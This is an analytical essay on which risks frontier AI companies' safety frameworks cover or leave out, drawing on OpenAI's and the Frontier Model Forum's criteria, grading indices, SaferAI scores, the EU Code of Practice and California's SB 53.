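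The Forum considers frameworks especially valuable for risks with four features:

- Marginal risk: the model adds to the danger and is not just a similarly effective alternative to existing tools, such as search engines.
- Severity and scale: the harm could be severe for many people, or cause economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars.
- Credibility: there is a credible route to extreme harm, even if the harm is unlikely.
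- Velocity and irreversibility: the harm could be instantaneous or permanent.

Much of the argument depends on the fourth feature. When a harm builds up slowly and people can repair it, a company can learn from the early cases and change what it does. It can't do that with a released pathogen, so it has to decide beforehand how it will act. This is also why frameworks contain thresholds and, in some cases, promises to stop development.

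The Forum adds two practical reasons. Sorting risks by severity lets a company spend most of its effort where the stakes are highest. Governments also generally acknowledge the dangers that frameworks address, whereas views of other AI risks may vary by culture, so it is easier to agree on a threshold for nerve agents than for offensive speech.

The Forum says consensus is emerging on three domains: CBRN weapons, advanced cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour. Each member's framework covered at least two of them.

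OpenAI's five criteria for tracking a capability are similar. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (2025) sums them up as "plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable". These are the latest criteria the company is known to have published.

| OpenAI's test | Nearest feature in the Forum's list |
|---|---|
| Plausible | Credibility |
| Measurable | None |
| Severe | Severity and scale |
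| Net new | Marginal risk |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Velocity and irreversibility |

A danger that nobody can yet measure would still qualify under the Forum's features, but OpenAI gives it the weaker status of a research category.

### Three omitted risks put through the tests

OpenAI has not published an assessment of every risk it leaves out. The table shows the results of applying OpenAI's tests to three such risks. These results are judgements that OpenAI might dispute.

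| Test | Fake intimate images | Reliability failures | Job loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Measurable | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Severe | Fail | Fail for single errors | Possible pass in total |
| Net new | Doubtful | Doubtful, except for agents | Doubtful |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Pass | Mixed | Mostly fail |

Fake intimate images pass the first two tests easily. The harm is already common, and a company can measure a model's contribution by sending it thousands of forbidden requests and counting how many it fulfills.

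The images do not meet the severity criterion, which for OpenAI starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Severe psychological harm to thousands of victims could arguably count as grave injury, but only if OpenAI added up separate incidents, and nothing in its choice of categories suggests that it does.

It is less clear whether fake pornography passes the "net new" test. Software for making it already existed in 2021, OpenAI's baseline year. It passes the Forum's version more easily, because one of the Forum's examples of marginal risk is a model that gives unskilled people an ability that once required far greater resources. "Nudify" apps do roughly that. The images clearly pass the last test, since a victim cannot take back a picture once it has spread.

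This result is a convincing reason not to treat fake nudes like pathogens, but it does little to justify having no firm commitment about them, because the argument for narrow scope assumes that a company's ordinary policies work. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised xAI over reports that its Grok chatbot had produced sexual images of children on a mass scale and that people had used it to "nudify" others, including minors. xAI's framework had thresholds for weapons and loss of control, but none that these harms would have triggered.

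Reliability failures are also plausible, and error rates are among the easiest properties of a model to measure. But these failures too do not meet the severity test, because a single wrong answer rarely harms many people. Bad advice is hardly new either, since people were already finding it online before 2021. The last test gives a mixed result, because a customer can recover money after a wrong refund decision but a patient may not recover from a wrong dose.

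This exclusion is mostly convincing for chatbots. A company can find and correct errors after release, and the Forum thinks ordinary risk management is enough in that situation. The exclusion is less convincing for agents that control payments or electricity, where one mistake could do severe damage and the 2021 baseline contains nothing comparable. Such a failure would arguably pass all five tests, so a company that sells agents for these settings should not exclude the whole category of reliability risks.

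Job loss is plausible, though economists still dispute how much of the recent fall in young people's employment AI has caused. It fails the measurability criterion because tests of a single model cannot predict employment. Unlike the other two, it could meet OpenAI's financial measure of severity. If two million workers each lost $50,000 a year for two years, their losses would total $200 billion, before counting any gains to employers and customers. It is doubtful, though, whether lost wages count as economic damage in OpenAI's sense.

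Automation was eliminating jobs long before 2021, so it is debatable whether job loss from AI is "net new". Job loss mostly fails the last test because it unfolds over years and governments can respond. The tests are convincing about whether job loss should have a threshold, but measurability and speed have little to do with how much harm people suffer. The argument from speed also assumes that somebody will use the extra time to act.

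Readers can also mistake an exclusion for a judgment that a risk is harmless. When OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked categories, *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. That describes the framework accurately, but OpenAI had argued only that the problem should be handled outside it.

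### The case against

One objection is that frameworks give uncertain disasters more attention than documented harm. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index criticised an "overly narrow definition of dangerous capabilities", found no discussion of how companies choose risks, and called the prevailing focus "out of touch with the reality of risks (including death)". The index describes a growing number of lawsuits alleging that chatbots encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm before they died by suicide. Courts have yet to settle many of these claims, but the deaths occurred, and nobody has yet used a chatbot to cause a pandemic.

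A defender of the frameworks can answer that everyday harms and catastrophic risks need different treatment. Companies can study lawsuits, complaints and incident reports and then improve their products, but they cannot learn from a pandemic in the same way. Both sides could accept this and still disagree about whether the companies' everyday safeguards are effective.

The index offers some evidence on whether an omission is a defect, because its reviewers graded frameworks separately from current harms. The current harms grade covers safety benchmark results, user privacy protection, watermarking, serious incidents and military use.

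| Company | Safety framework grade | Current harms grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | C- | D- |
| xAI | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | C- |
| DeepSeek | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F |

The three companies with the best frameworks also have the best grades for current harms, but the pattern does not hold among the rest. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, which have no published framework, did better on current harms than Meta and xAI, which have one. Nine companies are too few for a firm conclusion, and reviewers may hear more about incidents at American companies than at Chinese ones. Still, a company with a framework does not necessarily have its ordinary safeguards in order.

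The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that its own index's grades for current harms leave out hard-to-measure effects, including environmental harm, the erosion of users' independent thinking and the concentration of power. Critics face the same difficulty when they ask companies to cover more than the companies can measure.

Another objection is that developers choose the criteria they use to exclude a risk. The table compares several definitions of a severe or catastrophic event.

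| Source | People harmed | Financial damage |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| xAI's framework | More than 100 dead | More than $1 billion |
| UK National Risk Register | More than 1,000 dead | Tens of billions of pounds |
| Frontier Model Forum | "Many people" | Tens of billions of dollars |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |

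The companies' financial thresholds differ by a factor of more than a hundred. An accident that killed 300 people would be catastrophic by xAI's definition, if that definition covered the cause, but not by OpenAI's. So when a company says a risk is not severe enough, the reader needs to know which threshold it used.

A company can also change the standards it sets for itself. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) reports that xAI published specific capability thresholds in a draft and removed them from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, which xAI had released the month before, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks.

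The "net new" test is especially easy to shift because it depends on the baseline. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Meta asked whether a model enabled outcomes that people could not already achieve with existing tools, including other companies' frontier models. Once a rival had released a dangerous model, Meta's equivalent might no longer add anything new. The Forum warns that risk can build up gradually, which it calls "risk creep". A fixed baseline such as OpenAI's is meant to prevent this. Suppose each of ten successive models makes an attack 5% more likely to succeed than the one before. Each increase is small, but by the tenth model the attack is 63% more likely to succeed than at the start.

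The Forum concedes part of this objection. It says that companies can be open about their thresholds, but that deciding how much risk to accept in return for AI's benefits ultimately requires public debate and suitable governance.

### How well companies explain their exclusions

A company that leaves out a risk can at least explain why. As part of a wider study, Stelling and colleagues, most of them from the non-profit SaferAI, checked whether twelve companies did so. They scored each company's framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process. For each group, one researcher scored the frameworks and others reviewed the scores for consistency.

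Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 51%. The benchmark is deliberately ambitious, so the low scores partly reflect how young the field is.

Two criteria concern scope. One is how well the framework covers the main risks in the research literature, and the other is whether it justifies leaving any out.

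| Company | Overall score | Coverage of known risks | Justified exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 50% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 75% | 50% |
| G42 | 24% | 25% | 25% |
| Meta | 21% | 25% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 75% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 0% |
| Amazon | 18% | 25% | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 50% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 25% | 10% |
| Magic | 11% | 50% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 25% | 0% |
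| Cohere | 8% | 10% | 10% |

The median score is 25% for coverage and 10% for justified exclusions. Five companies justified none of their exclusions, and only OpenAI reached 50%. Google DeepMind tied with OpenAI for the best coverage but explained little of what it left out.

The overall score is a poor guide to scope because each of these two criteria makes up only 5% of it. Magic scored as well as Anthropic on coverage but came tenth overall, mostly because it was weak in other areas.

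Stelling and colleagues credit OpenAI and Meta with publishing criteria for including a risk, but find that neither explains why the categories it excludes fail to meet them. This is somewhat harsh on OpenAI, which gave reasons for dropping persuasion and nuclear weapons. Cohere explicitly excluded radiological and nuclear risks and self-replication because it considered studies of them "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". It still scored only 10%, because scores depend on whether reasons are backed by literature, threat modelling or outside experts. Even a weak reason is more useful than none, since others can check it against the research and dispute it.

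The study supports the complaint that companies rarely explain their exclusions, but it cannot help decide whether the usual short list of risks is too short. Its standard for a chatbot developer covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, manipulation, and loss of control through automated AI research. A framework could therefore get full marks for coverage without mentioning jobs, reliability or intimate images. Cohere, one of the few companies with entries on child sexual exploitation and discrimination, received the lowest coverage score of all.

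Some scores also warrant caution. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third. The study scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since replaced. It looked only at frameworks, so it gave no credit for reasons a company published elsewhere.

A company cannot have a considered reason for leaving out a risk it has not looked for. No company scored above 10% on processes for finding risks that nobody has yet identified. The first version of OpenAI's framework strongly emphasized such "unknown unknowns", but the second dropped that emphasis. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers do look for emerging risks, for example by studying how people use models after release. They may well do so, but their frameworks do not commit them to it.

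### The lists that lawmakers drew

Legislation provides a standard that the developer did not write. The two most relevant laws are the EU's AI Act, through its Code of Practice, and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53).

The EU Code lists four systemic risks (in the EU sense) that signatories must always assess: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Signatories are also expected to look for other risks from their models that fit the Act's broad definition. They could therefore add risks beyond the four, but each signatory initially decides for itself whether another risk qualifies.

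California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, describes it as the first state law of its kind to address potentially catastrophic AI risks. It requires large developers to publish frameworks, protects whistleblowers and mandates reporting of certain safety incidents. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

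The Act's definition of catastrophic risk has two parts. The first is size: a model must materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than a billion dollars in property damage, in a single incident. The second is the kind of incident. The model must do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or to a crime such as murder, assault, extortion or theft;
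- evade the control of its developer or user.

The Act also exempts harm from information that was already public in substantially the same form. This exemption is a legal version of the industry's marginal-risk test.

The table compares both lists with the named risks in the Report's 2026 edition.

| Named risk | EU Code's specified risks | SB 53's catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated content and criminal activity | No | Only very large theft or extortion by a model acting alone |
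| Influence and manipulation | Yes | No |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Only if the model acts without meaningful oversight |
| Biological and chemical risks | Yes | Yes |
| Reliability challenges | No | No |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes |
| Labour market impacts | No | No |
| Risks to human autonomy | Only where it overlaps with manipulation | No |

The EU list matches four of the eight named risks and California's matches three, one of them with a significant condition about human direction. Under that condition, California's list might not cover the 2025 intrusion in which attackers automated most of the work, because they still made the critical decisions.

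Neither list includes risks to jobs, so lawmakers in two places with very different approaches to regulation have also kept such risks out of frameworks. This gives the companies' position some support, but not independent support, because companies were writing these policies before either text existed and lawmakers built on that practice. Lawmakers may also have left these risks out because they think another law should deal with them.

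The laws have already led companies to fill some gaps. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, written with both laws in mind, covers persuasion again, in the form of harmful manipulation. According to the Future of Life Institute, the March 2026 version of Anthropic's equivalent, the Frontier Compliance Framework, has two tiers of thresholds for each of four risks: cyber offence, CBRN threats, harmful manipulation, and sabotage and loss of control. The lower cyber tier covers meaningful assistance with attacks, and the higher one covers fully autonomous operations.

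For each threshold, Anthropic must make a safety argument, and it has a process for deciding whether to add protections. Cyberattacks therefore count as covered, although Anthropic's better-known Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for them. Manipulation counts too, though Anthropic calls its approach to it exploratory. The index also shows that Meta's newer Advanced AI Scaling Framework, from April 2026, includes loss of control.

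Such a framework has legal force, at least on paper. As Stelling and colleagues explain, California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The penalty may discourage companies from making commitments about risks other than the catastrophic ones they have to address, because leaving those other risks out is legally safest.

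Outsiders may also struggle to detect violations. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the Act provides no systematic way to verify compliance. The advocacy group expects enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of California's attorney general.

A year later, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, was more hopeful. It describes SB 53 as a bargain in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies gain powers to check their claims. The main benefit is evidence that lawmakers can use to write better rules later.

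The two accounts differ less than they seem to, since Ziosi et al. agree that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. They also list choices the state has yet to make, including how detailed frameworks should be. When California makes that choice, it could expect companies to explain why they exclude particular risks. Ziosi et al. add that the state will need to respond to AI systems that fully automate AI research.

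### Four questions to ask about an omission

A reader who finds a risk missing from a framework can ask four questions.

It is better to judge whether a risk is severe by a measure that the developer did not write, such as SB 53's threshold of 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage. Most definitions leave out harm that adds up over many separate incidents, so the reader should also consider that harm and say when the judgment depends on it.

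Whether an omission is a defect depends partly on whether the developer can affect the risk. A company can make its own image generator refuse to undress people in photographs, but it can do little alone about employment across an economy. Where a company has little influence, its framework is the wrong place to look for a remedy, though the company may still have useful data.

Whether an omission is a defect depends partly on whether another document or law binds the developer. A usage policy often binds only customers, and a research report binds nobody. A law, or a second framework with its own thresholds, is a much stronger constraint.

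Whether an omission is a defect depends partly on whether the company explains it. The explanation should name the test that the risk fails and, ideally, give the evidence. A company that writes "not severe enough" without saying how it measures severity has explained very little.

The omission is a defect in the company's commitments if the answers to the first two questions are yes and the answer to the third is no. A good explanation does not remove the defect, but it lets others challenge the decision. If something else binds the company, a missing explanation is a lesser fault, which the company could fix with a sentence and a cross-reference.

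| Omission | Severe? | Can the developer affect it? | Bound elsewhere? | Explained? | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Yes | Yes | Yes, in its compliance framework | In part | No defect in coverage |
| Persuasion, in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Disputed | Yes | Yes, in its governance framework | Yes | No defect in coverage |
| Intimate images, at most companies | Yes, in total | Yes | Weakly, by rules for customers | Rarely | A defect, though a capability threshold would not fix it |
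| Errors by agents in critical systems | Yes | Yes | In part, by rules for customers | Rarely | A defect for companies that sell such agents |
| Job loss, at every company | Possibly, in total | Slightly | No | Rarely | No defect in the framework, but a case for publishing data |

Some of these answers could change quickly. New legislation on intimate images would alter the third column, and the answer there may already differ between countries. If one company came to dominate the market for office software agents, it would find it harder to claim that it had little influence on jobs.

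The second question is the most open to abuse, because nearly every developer can argue that its rivals would do the same thing. That argument has some force for job loss but much less for intimate images. A developer that stops its own model from producing them protects the people whose photographs its users would have uploaded, whatever its competitors decide.
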